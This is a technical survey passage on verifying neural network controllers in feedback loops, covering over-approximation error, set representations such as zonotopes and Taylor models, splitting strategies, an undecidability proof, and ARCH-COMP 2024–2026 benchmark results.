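| 30 | almost 0 | 0.30 | over 500 | 0.17 |

Fresh noise at every step keeps the set from shrinking below a certain size, so the verifier always has to relax the controller over a range at least that wide, and the relaxation error never disappears. This error also widens the set, which makes the next relaxation looser. In this example the two effects balance only if the noise bound ε is at most 1/9.6, or about 0.104. The analysis gives a usable result when ε is slightly below that value but eventually gives none when ε is slightly above it.

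The change is sudden because the relaxation error grows with the square of the range. The error of an unstable ReLU neuron can instead grow in proportion to the range. If the relaxation error were 0.3(r + ε), the computed radius would always settle, but at 5ε instead of the true 1.4ε. If it were 0.5(r + ε), any noise would make the computed radius grow forever.

Safety may still be provable over a short horizon. With ε = 0.12 and a start of 0.1, the computed radius stays below 0.5 for 15 steps, so the verifier can prove a safety limit of 0.5 for those steps but not for the sixteenth. A controller that acts more often usually controls better, but it also takes more steps to cover the same time. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) cites earlier studies in which raising the control frequency reduced the region of states that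 could be proved safe, because some error enters at every step. For an aircraft that taxis by camera, the paper removes the steps by analyzing a controller that acts continuously. It approximates the network with linear models, each valid in one region and widened to cover its error.

### The wrapping effect

With one state variable, the reachable set in this example is an interval, which two numbers describe exactly. With two or more variables, the set also has a shape, and enclosing it in a simpler shape at every step causes the wrapping effect.

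*Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) uses the mathematician Ramon Moore's classic example of a frictionless oscillator, x′ = y and y′ = −x. Its motion rotates the plane, so a square of possible states turns around the origin without changing size. Suppose a verifier can store only boxes with sides parallel to the axes. After a turn of 45 degrees, a square 0.1 wide stands on its corner, and the smallest such box around it is √2 times as wide. After eight turns, the true square is back where it began, but the computed box, enlarged by a factor of √2 at each turn, is 16 times as wide, or 1.6. Shorter steps make this worse. As the angle per step goes to zero, the growth factor per revolution approaches e^(2π), about 535.

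The box loses the relation between x and y. In the square on its corner, the largest x occurs only with the middle value of y, but the box allows it with every y in its range. The next step then treats x and y as independent, which causes the dependency problem.

Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, gives a more practical example, a digital filter in which each output is 1.8 times the previous output minus 0.9 times the one before, plus an input. The real filter is stable, and its output settles near 14, but the width of the computed interval grows from 0.1 to 117 after ten steps and to about 10³³ after a hundred. Widths add even when intervals are subtracted, so the minus sign that stabilizes the filter becomes a plus in the recurrence for the width. The iteration's matrix A has a long-run growth factor per step (its *spectral radius*) of 0.95, but the widths grow according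 to |A|, the matrix of absolute values, whose growth factor is 2.2. Feedback control depends heavily on such minus signs, so its computed intervals can grow in the same way.

One remedy, due to Rudolf Lohner, is to rotate the box with the set. At each step, the method chooses new axes from the matrix that moves the states. For a fixed A, the width from the initial set then shrinks at the filter's true rate, apart from a constant factor. Choosing new axes takes on the order of d³ operations per step for d state variables, instead of d² for fixed axes. *Algorithm for rigorous integration of Delay Differential Equations* (2016) describes another part of Lohner's idea, which is to store the uncertainty from the initial set separately from the errors from each step. In a noisy control loop, the initial uncertainty may fade quickly, but each step adds new errors.

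### Sets that keep dependencies

A *zonotope* avoids the problem in Moore's example completely. It consists of all the points

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + βₕgₕ, with every β between −1 and 1.

The vector c is the centre, and the vectors g are called *generators*. A square has two generators, one parallel to each pair of opposite sides. The verifier can rotate a zonotope exactly by rotating c and the generators, so the square never grows. To add two independent zonotopes, it adds their centres and puts their generators in one list.

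Because each β can affect several variables at once, it records that they vary together. Trapiello and colleagues extend this record around the control loop by giving every β a name, so that terms with the same name can cancel. In the small loop, let x = 0.1s₁ and δ = 0.1s₂. Then u = −0.07s₁ − 0.07s₂, and the next state is

0.12s₁ − 0.07s₁ − 0.07s₂ = 0.05s₁ − 0.07s₂.

The radius is 0.05 + 0.07 = 0.12, as it should be.

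Zonotopes handle ReLU neurons less well. For an unstable neuron, a common method encloses the graph in a band between two parallel lines and adds a new symbol for the position within the band. The band has exactly twice the area of the triangle that other relaxations use. *Star sets* can represent the triangle because they allow linear constraints on the β values in addition to their limits. But finding the largest value of a state variable in a star set requires solving a linear program, whereas for a zonotope it only requires adding up absolute values.

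Star sets can even represent the possible outputs of a ReLU network exactly, if the verifier splits the set at every unstable neuron. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) points out that this can produce up to 2ᵛ sets for v neurons. In a control loop, each of these sets is a starting set for the next step. Early tools therefore had to enclose them together in convex hulls or boxes, which often reintroduced a large over-approximation error.

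Straight-sided sets also fit badly when the plant or the controller bends the set of states. *Taylor models* can follow such bending by writing each state variable as a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval, the *remainder*, that covers the polynomial's error. Adding two Taylor models adds their polynomials and their remainders. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) also gives the rule for products, which multiplies each remainder by the range of the other polynomial. A remainder can therefore grow quickly when the sets are wide.

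Sensor noise is particularly difficult to handle here because it is not a function of the initial state. The simplest choice is to put it in the remainder. In the small loop, the polynomial part then correctly halves at every step, but the remainder is an ordinary interval. The verifier adds 1.2 times the remainder of x to 0.7 times the same remainder from u, so the radius of the remainder again follows 1.9ρ + 0.07. Starting from zero, it grows to 0.07, 0.20, 0.46 and 0.94. Keeping the dependency on the initial state does not prevent this growth, because most of the uncertainty comes from the noise.

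*Shrink wrapping* deals with this by absorbing the remainder into a slightly larger polynomial set, after which the dependencies apply to the remainder as well. Another method carries the remainders forward as symbols. Le and colleagues use both for controllers that run gradient descent inside every control step. Their quadcopter example covers 50 control steps with five gradient updates in each, so errors can accumulate over 250 updates as well as through the motion of the plant.

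A *polynomial zonotope* is a zonotope whose β values may be multiplied together. It can exactly represent the piece of a parabola formed by the points (α, α²), with α between −1 and 1, while an ordinary zonotope can only enclose that curve in a much larger region. Kochdumper and colleagues approximate each neuron with a quadratic function and add the largest possible error. For a ReLU whose input z lies between −1 and 1, their formula gives (z + 1)²/4, which is never below the ReLU and exceeds it by at most 0.25. This curved band is half as high as the zonotope's straight one. Polynomial zonotopes can be added and multiplied without further approximation, but each layer of the network makes the polynomials longer.

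The choice of polynomial also matters when sets are wide. A Taylor polynomial is most accurate at the centre of the set, and for many functions it becomes useless beyond a certain distance, however many terms it has. Xie and Alanwar use Chebyshev polynomials, which spread the error over the whole set. For 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, the enclosure built from a degree-10 T​aylor polynomial is 30 million times as wide as the true range, while the Chebyshev enclosure of the same degree is 1.3 times as wide. In some of their control loops, switching to Chebyshev polynomials gave a proof where the result had been "unknown". The advantage disappears when the plant's equations are themselves polynomials, because there is nothing to approximate.

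### A new variable for every new error

The sensor's error at the next step may differ from its error at this one, so it needs a symbol of its own. In the small loop, the state after two steps is

0.025s₁ − 0.035s₂ − 0.07s₃,

and after t steps there are t + 1 symbols. Using s₂ twice would assume a constant error, which is unsound for a noisy sensor. With the overreacting pump controller, x⁺ = −0.5x − 1.5δ, and errors of up to 10 mg/dl, glucose that starts on target can be 22.5 away from it after two steps. A repeated symbol would give only 7.5.

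Relaxing a neuron or a plant equation adds symbols too. Some can be merged without loss. If the plant is linear and has a single control input, all the new sensor and relaxation errors act through that input and push the state in the same direction, so one generator can replace them. Generators from different steps usually can't be merged, because the plant has since changed the direction of the older ones. Over 100 steps with four state variables, that leaves up to 104 generators. If the plant is nonlinear and its approximation adds one generator per state variable at each step, the total is 504.

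A few hundred generators are manageable for an ordinary zonotope, but the number of terms in a polynomial grows much faster as variables are added. A polynomial of degree 4 in four variables has at most 70 terms. Adding four sensor errors for each of ten steps gives 44 variables and up to 194,580 terms. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) avoids this growth by allowing only linear or nearly quadratic polynomials, so a state with n variables always needs on the order of n² numbers. This fixed size suits graphics processors, but whatever the short polynomial can't express goes into the remainder, where its dependencies are lost.

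The usual way to limit the number of generators in a zonotope is to replace the less important ones with a few new ones that cover them. One method encloses the surplus generators in a box, which restarts the wrapping effect for part of the set. Another stretches some of the remaining generators until they cover the surplus. *RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026) chooses between the two methods for each generator separately, by estimating how much excess each would cause after the next step. If that step rotates the plane by 45 degrees, boxing a generator that lies along an axis causes no extra growth in that step, but boxing a diagonal one doubles the total width it contributes afterwards.

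On eleven nonlinear test scenarios, RAZeR gave tighter sets than four established methods in almost all cases, and took about 10 percent more time on average. Some runs with the older methods failed because the sets exploded in size, which suggests that the merging rule can decide whether a proof succeeds. RAZeR did worse on two groups of problems, probably because it predicted the next step badly.

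Other recent representations add variables that can take only two values, such as on and off for a neuron. These *hybrid zonotopes* can store many separate pieces as one object, without listing them. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses them for controllers with an internal memory. The size of the exact set grows in proportion to the total number of unstable neurons over all steps, so the method limits this growth by replacing some neurons with their triangles. Xie, Zhang and Alanwar (2025), in *Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes*, combine two-valued variables with polynomials for plants that bend the set and switch between modes. *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (2026) multiplies two polynomial sets exactly by first matching the variables they share.

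None of these eliminates the new errors. A verifier can store each error separately, which takes more memory and computation as they accumulate, or merge it with others and overestimate the set of possible states, which later steps may magnify.

### Several steps in one calculation

A verifier can also treat several steps as a single problem instead of storing a set after each one. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls this *symbolic* analysis, as distinct from *concrete* analysis, which computes one set after another. In Moore's example, a symbolic analysis of a whole revolution gives the original square with no growth. Revol tests the same idea on linear systems and finds that interval calculations converge if each one covers enough steps.

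With a neural controller, the single problem contains a copy of the network for every step, including its unstable neurons, and all the sensor errors. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes the choice between solving this problem and analyzing one step at a time as a trade-off between tightness and computation. It uses the one-step approach. Its method has to repeat the analysis often during training, so speed matters more.

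DeepNNC, the closed-loop tool that Zhang and colleagues built, treats the state at a given time as one function of the initial state. It runs the system from selected initial states and uses a Lipschitz constant to bound the states reachable from those in between. Each time point gets its own calculation, so errors in the bounds don't carry over from one to the next. But the search nests one dimension inside another, so computing time rises steeply with the number of inputs. Their model has no sensor noise. Adding it would make each reading's error at each step another input, so four readings over 100 steps would add 400 dimensions to the search.

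### No limit on the number of steps

All of these methods cover only a finite number of control steps. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that without such a limit, it is undecidable in general whether a system with a ReLU controller can ever get from a set of initial states to a set of target states.

The proof uses a control loop to simulate a *two-counter machine*, a kind of program with numbered lines and two counters that hold whole numbers. A line can add one to a counter, subtract one from a counter unless it is already zero, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. The last line stops the program. Although these programs are very simple, no algorithm can tell for every one of them whether it will stop.

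Schilling and Zimmermann let the state of the plant consist of three numbers, the current line p and the counters c₁ and c₂. The network reads them and computes what they will be after one instruction. The plant simply adopts the network's output as its new state. To build the network, they need a part that detects whether line k is the current one. With y = ReLU(p − k + 1), the expression

a = ReLU(y − 2·ReLU(y − 1))

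is 1 if p = k and 0 for every other whole number p. An instruction to increase a counter can then add a to it, which has no effect unless the program is on that line. ReLU(c₁ − a) decreases the first counter without letting it fall below zero. For a jump, ReLU(a − c₁) is 1 only if the line is current and the counter is zero.

Each control step now carries out one instruction, and the system reaches a state with p on the last line if and only if the program stops. A verifier that always gave the right answer could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which no algorithm can do. The construction needs only one initial state and a network with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights. One hidden layer is enough if the network can have more inputs and outputs.

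The impossibility comes from allowing any number of steps. One can find out whether the program stops within 288 steps by running it for 288 steps. Checking a set of initial states described by linear constraints is harder, but still possible if the plant is piecewise linear. Then 288 copies of the controller and plant form one piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces to check. Without a limit on the number of steps, a search through longer and longer runs will eventually find an unsafe state if the system can reach one, but it will never end if the system is safe. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that such a one-sided search works for a class of plants that includes linear systems with several modes, such as models of adaptive cruise control.

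The construction also relies on counters that can grow without limit and that the network reads exactly. Glucose levels are bounded, and no sensor is exact. The proof doesn't show whether the question stays undecidable when every reading may be off by some fixed amount.

For the small loop with ε = 0.10 and the assumed relaxation error, a proof that covers all future steps is easy. If the state starts in any interval around zero with a radius between 0.3 and 0.5, the computed next set lies inside the same interval, so this single step proves that the interval is an invariant set. With ε = 0.12, no interval around zero passes this test, although the true system never leaves the interval of radius 0.168 once it is inside.

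## Reducing the over-approximation error, and what each remedy costs

The loop x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.7(x + δ) stays within 0.168 of zero if it starts within 0.1 of zero and the sensor error δ is at most 0.12 in magnitude. However, the assumed relaxation error of 0.5(r + ε)² makes the computed radius r grow without limit. Several methods can reduce this kind of error, but each removes only part of it, and most multiply the computation required.

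### Splitting the initial states

The simplest remedy is to split the set of allowed initial states into pieces, propagate each piece over the whole horizon, and take the union of the results. The controller's relaxation is tighter on a smaller piece, and the pieces can be processed in parallel because they are independent.

Everett and colleagues measured the effect on a *double integrator*, a plant with a position and a velocity in which the control input acts as an acceleration. The controller has two layers of five neurons. To measure the error, they simulated many runs and drew the smallest box around the simulated states. An error of 34 means that the computed box exceeds this one by 34 times its area. (Simulations can miss reachable states, so the true excess is probably somewhat smaller.)

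| Method | Pieces | Time in seconds | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network and plant bounded separately | 1 | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| Linear bounds kept (Reach-LP) | 1 | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Linear bounds kept (Reach-LP) | 16 | 0.263 | 34 |
| Semidefinite program (Reach-SDP) | 1 | 42.57 | 207 |
| Semidefinite program (Reach-SDP) | 16 | 670.26 | 12 |

With 16 pieces, Reach-LP took about 15 times as long, but its error fell by a factor of 47. It was then both faster and tighter than the unsplit semidefinite program, a kind of optimization that takes much more computation.

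This system has only two state variables, so 16 pieces can divide each range into four. For a quadrotor with six state variables, halving every range takes 64 pieces. The same paper bounds the states of a model of part of the International Space Station, with 270 state variables, in about 25 seconds without splitting, but halving every range would take 2²⁷⁰ pieces. Everett and colleagues therefore also tried repeatedly halving only the piece whose computed set extends furthest beyond the simulated states.

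Splitting does little against sensor noise, because the full range of sensor errors still applies to every piece at every later step. Even if the initial set of the small loop is split so finely that each piece is a single state, the computed radius after one step with ε = 0.12 is already 0.091, close to the 0.1 that the unsplit analysis started from. The radius then stays below 0.5 for 16 steps instead of 15, and no number of pieces can improve on that. In practice, the sign of this failure is that the computed set keeps growing in every piece, at much the same rate however many pieces there are.

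The double integrator in the table has no noise, but Everett and colleagues can account for measurement noise in their bounds. They widen the box of readings before relaxing the network, then add the worst error that the linear bounds permit. For the quadrotor, they assumed errors of up to 0.001 in each of the six readings and disturbances of up to 0.005. Bounding 12 control steps took 0.11 seconds, and the boxes stayed small enough to be useful. Their method takes the same time on a single unsplit piece, so they apparently report no results that combine splitting with noise.

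### Splitting the readings at every step

A verifier can reduce the effect of later noise by splitting the readings again at each step. If it halves the range of readings in the small loop, the quadratic relaxation error drops to a quarter:

r⁺ = 0.5r + 0.7ε + 0.125(r + ε)².

With ε = 0.12, splitting the range into two parts makes the radius settle near 0.19 instead of growing forever. Four parts give 0.173 and eight give 0.169, compared with the true value of 0.168. Splitting into two also raises the largest noise bound at which the radius settles from about 0.104 to about 0.417. Splitting helps less with errors that grow only in proportion to the range. For example, two parts reduce a relaxation error of 0.5(r + ε), which made the radius grow under any noise, to 0.25(r + ε). The radius then settles at 3.8ε, compared with the true value of 1.4ε.

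The time and memory needed depend on whether the verifier merges the results after each step. With four state variables, halving each range gives 16 parts. If the verifier merges the results into one set each time, 200 steps take 3,200 subproblems, or 32 seconds at a hundred subproblems a second. If it keeps them separate, each part leads to 16 more at the next step, and the last step alone has 16²⁰⁰ subproblems. At the same speed, the fifth step takes about three hours and the seventh takes a month, so the verifier times out or runs out of memory.

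With two variables, merging brings back the wrapping effect, a disadvantage that does not appear in the small loop, where two adjoining intervals form another interval. Suppose the verifier cuts Moore's rotating square into quarters, turns them by 45 degrees and encloses them all in one box. That box is still √2 times as wide as the square, so splitting has gained nothing. If the verifier instead encloses each quarter in its own box, the boxes start at half the width but still grow by a factor of 16 per revolution. The verifier has to start with 256 pieces for the boxes to be no wider than the original square after one revolution, and with 65,536 for two revolutions.

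*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, a 2024 paper on controllers that steer by camera, covers the possible states with rectangular cells from a fixed grid, follows each cell for m steps, and then covers the results with cells from the same grid. The grid's size limits the number of cells, and if the set stops gaining new cells, it is invariant. But rounding outwards to cell edges adds error each time. In the small loop, rounding by h at every step would widen the final radius by roughly 2h. Following each cell for several steps before rounding reduces this error but makes each subproblem larger.

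Cells can be larger far from obstacles, where a loose bound is enough to show that they are safe. In *Failing with Grace*, Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021) train a controller to steer a robot around obstacles. After each round of training, they subdivide the cells whose computed next states overlap with unsafe ones, and merge cells where they can. They report noticeably fewer cells than uniform subdivision needs for the same tightness. The reduction is limited, though, because in many dimensions the boundary of the unsafe region itself passes through many cells. A grid with 20 cells per side and four state variables has 160,000 cells, and a flat boundary passes through about 8,000 of them.

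### Raising the polynomial degree

Tools that replace the controller with a Bernstein polynomial can also raise its degree. *ReachNN* (2019) mentions an earlier method, based on piecewise polynomials, that keeps the error small by using more pieces or a higher degree. Both remedies reduce only the difference between the polynomial and the controller, not the errors from the plant's equations or from the shape of the stored set.

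Of the two, the degree is often the more expensive. Halving the general error guarantee takes four times the degree, which with four readings means about 256 times as many sample points. Cutting every side of the box in half also halves the guaranteed error, and takes 16 boxes with the old number of points in each. (If the controller is smooth, the actual error falls faster than the guarantee.)

The tool then has to substitute the polynomial into the plant's equations. A polynomial of degree 6 in each of four readings can have 2,401 terms, and one of degree 12 in each can have 28,561. If the tool multiplies such polynomials together at every control step, it may run out of memory long before it reaches its time limit.

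### The Cocktail study

Wang and colleagues combined Bernstein polynomials with splitting in 2021, and their claim about noisy readings came from that work. Their method, Cocktail, is mainly a way to build a controller. It uses reinforcement learning to find weights, which depend on the current state, for mixing the outputs of several existing controllers, called experts. The mixture performs well, but it contains all the experts plus a network that computes the weights, and the tools of the time could not verify it.

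A second stage, *robust distillation*, trains a single student network to imitate the mixture. With a fixed probability, training shifts the student's reading by the full permitted amount in the direction that increases its error, and the student must still produce the mixture's output for the true state. Otherwise, the student trains on the correct reading. Training also penalizes large weights. The shifted readings and the penalty both push down the student's Lipschitz constant, which makes the student easier to approximate with polynomials.

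Wang and colleagues tested three nonlinear systems: the Van der Pol oscillator, a system with three state variables, and a cart that balances a pole. They compared robust distillation with direct distillation, which has neither the shifted readings nor the penalty. The table gives the figure for direct distillation first. The Lipschitz figures are upper bounds from the usual layer-by-layer product.

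| System | State variables | Lipschitz limit | Safe control rate under attack | Safe control rate under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | 2 | 20.5, 7.6 | 95.2%, 98.8% | 98.4%, 98.8% |
| Three-variable system | 3 | 12.1, 7.1 | 91.6%, 98.2% | 96%, 98.8% |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 126.1, 72.5 | 92.2%, 96% | 96.4%, 98.4% |

The attacks and the noise amounted to 10 to 15 percent of the bound on the state. The percentages from the simulations are estimates based on 500 random starts per system, and they prove nothing about other starts. Some differences are tiny. For the oscillator under noise, the difference between 98.4 and 98.8 percent is two runs out of 500.

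The formal analysis covered two of the systems and assumed correct sensor readings. For the oscillator, computing an invariant set took about 32 minutes for the robustly distilled network and about 11 hours for the directly distilled network, whose Lipschitz bound was 2.7 times as large. The longer computation used higher-degree polynomials but still left a slightly larger approximation error, so it gave a smaller invariant set. For the three-variable system, the tool proved the robustly distilled network safe for 15 control steps within minutes. On the directly distilled network, it crashed with a memory fault after computing 12 reachable sets.

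Wang and colleagues wrote that accurate computation under attacks and noise was "still quite challenging with the current formal analysis techniques", because the over-approximation error could not be reduced in reasonable time. They relied on the 500 simulations partly for that reason and partly because some of the controllers they compared could not be analyzed formally even with correct readings. The paper cites the 2019 ReachNN paper for the claim and reports no measurements of its own from a verification run under noise. Without a running time, a computed set or the point at which a tool stopped, a reader can't tell how far the tools fell short.

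The published numbers make the claim plausible. The proof for the three-variable system started from a box measuring 0.005 by 0.005 by 0.01, about one four-millionth the volume of the region that contains the permitted starts. Every variable in that region lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so noise of 10 percent means an error of up to 0.05 in each reading. Adding this error enlarges the box of readings to 0.105 by 0.105 by 0.11, about 4,900 times the original volume. The tool would have had to approximate the controller over this larger box at the first step, and over one at least as large as the noise at every later step. The approximation error also enters the plant as a disturbance unrelated to the state, so the later calculation can't cancel any of it.

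### Keeping more dependencies

Splitting reduces the error from lost dependencies by making the sets smaller, but a verifier can also avoid losing the dependencies. In the double-integrator experiment, the method with an error of 654,556 uses CROWN only to find the range of control inputs. Reach-LP keeps CROWN's linear bounds, which reduces the error to 1,590 and takes slightly less time. A verifier should therefore probably keep these bounds before it tries splitting.

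Tracking further dependencies takes much more computing time. Reach-SDP describes each neuron with quadratic constraints, which let it use relations that separate linear bounds miss. Its error is 207, but it takes about 2,500 times as long as Reach-LP. For a controller with ten hidden layers of five neurons each, it needed more than 800 seconds, while Reach-LP took less than one.

With Taylor models, a rapidly growing remainder is an early sign of failure. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) gives an example from POLAR, a Taylor-model verifier, in which the remainder for the controller's output grew from ±0.98 at the third control step to ±4.47 at the fourth. Most of the excess came from approximating the network. Once the remainder makes up most of the set's width, longer polynomials in the initial state help little. *POLAR-Express*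 (2023), a later version of the tool, bounds the network on several processor threads in parallel. This makes each step faster to compute, but the remainder can still grow from one step to the next.

Computed reachable sets can grow because the bounds are loose or because the system itself is unstable, and comparing them with simulations helps to tell which. *OVERT* (2021), which introduces another verification method, plots its computed sets against the region spanned by a million simulated runs. If the computed set grows and the simulated region doesn't, over-approximation is the likely cause.

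### Several steps in one problem

Symbolic analysis removes the error that comes from storing a simplified set after each step. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) points out that working one step at a time would add no error if the stored sets were exact. Since they are not, symbolic analysis instead requires the states at all the intermediate steps to form one run of the system.

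It doesn't automatically remove relaxation error. In the small loop it would gain nothing, because the set of values of a single variable has no shape to lose and the linear dependency is already captured. The gain is larger if the solver also treats the network exactly, which it can do with a yes-or-no variable for every unstable neuron at each step. With three layers of 100 neurons, a ten-step problem has up to 3,000 such variables. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) identifies scalability as the key challenge for this approach. Sensor errors add only 40 continuous variables for four readings over ten steps, but they widen the range of readings, which makes more neurons unstable.

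Practical tools therefore mix long and short problems. *OVERT* includes a pendulum with a neural controller. The step-by-step sets were too loose to prove it safe, but the mixed analysis succeeded. For one of the controllers, the mixed analysis used two problems of ten steps, one of five and 22 of a single step. It took just under 12 minutes, compared with less than four for the step-by-step analysis. In another example the improvement was smaller, partly because the long problems had to cover fewer steps to keep them from becoming too large.

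A solver that runs out of time on such a problem usually still has a valid but loose bound, so timeouts are easy to overlook. When *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* compared backward analyses, an older tool, HyBReach-MILP, often reached the limit of 900 seconds per calculation. It still returned sound sets, but on the two harder systems they had 11 to 15 times the volume of those from the new method before any refinement.

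### Working backward from the unsafe states

FABRIC, published in 2026, also reduces the number of steps over which errors can accumulate. It follows the permitted starting states forward for F steps, then works backward from the unsafe region for B steps to find every state that might lead there. F and B add up to the horizon. The system is safe if no forward set contains an unsafe state and the last forward set doesn't overlap any backward set. The proof is sound because both kinds of set are over-approximations.

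Backward steps are harder than forward ones. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero may have received any negative number, so its output barely narrows down the earlier state. FABRIC first assumes that the earlier state could be anywhere in the system's operating range, and computes a box for it. It then repeats the calculation with this box as the new range, until the volume hardly changes or it has done ten rounds. For an aircraft model with six state variables, repeating the calculation reduced the volume of the backward set by a factor of about 200. With the smallest controller, it increased the computation time from 78 seconds to 1,166.

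The combined method saves time only on problems that are already slow to verify. For a cart with a simple forward analysis, proving that the system avoids the unsafe region took about three times as long as before. For a car with 50 control steps and the largest controller, the time fell from 2,928 seconds to 409, although only the last three steps ran backward. For the aircraft model with the largest controller, it fell from 7,223 seconds to 4,182. To prove that the system also reaches a goal, FABRIC needs a separate backward analysis. Even then, it was two to almost four times as fast as forward analysis on the car, but it was slower on the aircraft.

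These results don't settle the claim about noisy readings, because FABRIC's model assumes that the controller always reads the present state correctly. The model does let a disturbance change the next state, but only the car has a nonzero disturbance, of at most 0.0001 in one variable. With noisy readings, the backward sets would be larger, because they would have to include every state from which some permitted error could lead to the unsafe region. Even with perfect sensors, the aircraft proof takes 70 minutes for ten control steps.

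### Exact sets

Exact sets would remove the over-approximation error. For a ReLU controller and a linear plant, star sets can represent them, but only if the verifier splits the set at every unstable neuron. With five unstable neurons at each step, one set can become 32 after the first step and about 10¹⁵ after the tenth. The verifier may run out of memory even if it discards the empty sets.

Other kinds of network and plant have fewer exact methods. *ReachNN* discusses a way to convert a controller with smooth neurons exactly into a *hybrid system*, a model that combines continuous equations with switching. Existing tools for hybrid systems can then analyze the whole loop, but the converted model may be prohibitively large, and those tools usually over-approximate its reachable sets anyway. According to *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation*, existing model-based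 methods generally don't support exact sets for nonlinear plants.

Where exact computation is possible, it also makes a failed proof unambiguous, because the verifier can find a permitted starting state and sensor errors that lead to any unsafe state in the set.

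## What the tools prove on shared benchmarks

Running times from separate papers are hard to compare because the papers use different test systems and computers. A yearly competition at the workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems (ARCH) runs every tool on the same problems and the same server. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round for neural network controllers, in which four tools attempted twelve benchmarks on a 64-core machine with 995 GB of memory. The participants choose the benchmarks together, and the organizers do not rank the tools.

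CORA represents the possible states with polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant, and JuliaReach combines Taylor models with zonotopes. These three tools model a controller that reads the state at fixed time steps and holds its output in between. The fourth tool, immrax, uses intervals and polytopes together with CROWN's bounds. It solves a slightly different problem because it models a controller that updates its output continuously.

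### Results in 2026

Some benchmarks have several versions, making 23 cases in all. The table covers 15 of these cases, with times in seconds. "Open" means the tool reached no verdict, and a dash means the report gives no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.12 | proved, 0.49 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | proved, 9.0 | proved, 2.9 | – | proved, 66 |
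| TORA, tanh controller | proved, 2.4 | proved, 5.9 | proved, 0.04 | proved, 0.12 |
| TORA, sigmoid controller | proved, 4.7 | proved, 7.1 | proved, 0.04 | proved, 0.15 |
| Unicycle | proved, 8.0 | proved, 10.5 | – | proved, 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 | proved, 0.65 | refuted, 0.03 | proved, 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | open, 5.6 | proved, 67 | – | proved, 825 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | refuted, 5.6 | refuted, 1.2 | – | refuted, 0.39 |
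| Airplane | refuted, 6.8 | refuted, 6.1 | – | refuted, 1.9 |
| Attitude control | proved, 5.2 | proved, 3.2 | unclear, 0.92 | proved, 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 | proved, 3,466 | – | open, 9.5 |
| Spacecraft docking | open, 95 | – | – | open, 7.5 |
| Navigation, standard training | proved, 412 | proved, 135 | – | open |
| Navigation, robust training | proved, 2.3 | proved, 22 | proved, 33 | proved, 7.6 |
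| Cart and pole | smaller initial set only, 227 | open, 6.5 | – | – |

(TORA is a cart on a spring, which a rotating weight has to steady. CROWN-Reach's entry for the cart and pole appears in the report under the name "Balancing", which is apparently the same benchmark. For attitude control, the results table lists immrax as having refuted the property, but the accompanying text has it proving the property.)

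The remaining eight cases belong to VerticalCAS, a system that advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. CORA and CROWN-Reach each proved three of these cases and refuted five, always in less than half a second. JuliaReach attempted four, proving two and refuting two.

Excluding immrax, which used a different model, the tools together settled 21 of the 23 cases, proving 14 and refuting seven. Spacecraft docking and the cart and pole stayed open. No refutation took more than seven seconds, because a single run that violates the requirement is enough to refute a case. For the "more robust" double pendulum, which has tighter limits than the "less robust" one, simulating from just the corner of the initial set where every variable has its highest value produced such a run.

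No tool did best on every benchmark. The quadrotor has twelve state variables and a controller with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. CORA proved its property in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and had to divide the initial set into 1,024 pieces. The server's specification lists no graphics processor, so CROWN-Reach may have run without the hardware that speeds up its computation of network bounds. JuliaReach found no proof, and a researcher who had only that tool could reasonably but wrongly have concluded that the problem itself was intractable in practice. On the "less robust" double pendulum, CORA was the one that failed.

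Training also greatly affected verification time. Both navigation controllers have two hidden layers of 64 neurons and steer the same simulated robot around the same obstacle. The developers trained one on individual states and the other on whole sets of states. CORA needed 412 seconds for the first and 2.3 seconds for the second.

### Changes since 2025

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff et al., 2025) gives results for the same twelve benchmarks on the same hardware. Every verdict is unchanged for the four tools that took part in both years. The main change is in JuliaReach's speed, after its developers rewrote its Taylor model code. Its proof for the double pendulum now takes 14 minutes instead of 40, and its proof for TORA with the ReLU controller takes 66 seconds instead of 232. A few of its other runs became slightly slower.

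A fifth tool, NNV, which uses star sets, competed in 2025 but not in 2026. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues list nine proofs and six refutations for it and attribute its undecided cases to loose bounds. For the single pendulum, NNV split the initial set into 1,400 pieces and needed 99 seconds, while CROWN-Reach proved the same property in 0.6 seconds.

The last new proof by a returning tool was CORA's, for the navigation controller with standard training. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) lists that case as undecided after eight seconds. A year later CORA proved it, but the proof took seven minutes and repeated splitting. Over the same year, CORA's time for the quadrotor fell from 215 seconds to 30.

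Progress stalled in 2026 partly because only two benchmark cases were left that no tool had settled. The networks are also small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues call for larger networks and harder plants in future rounds.

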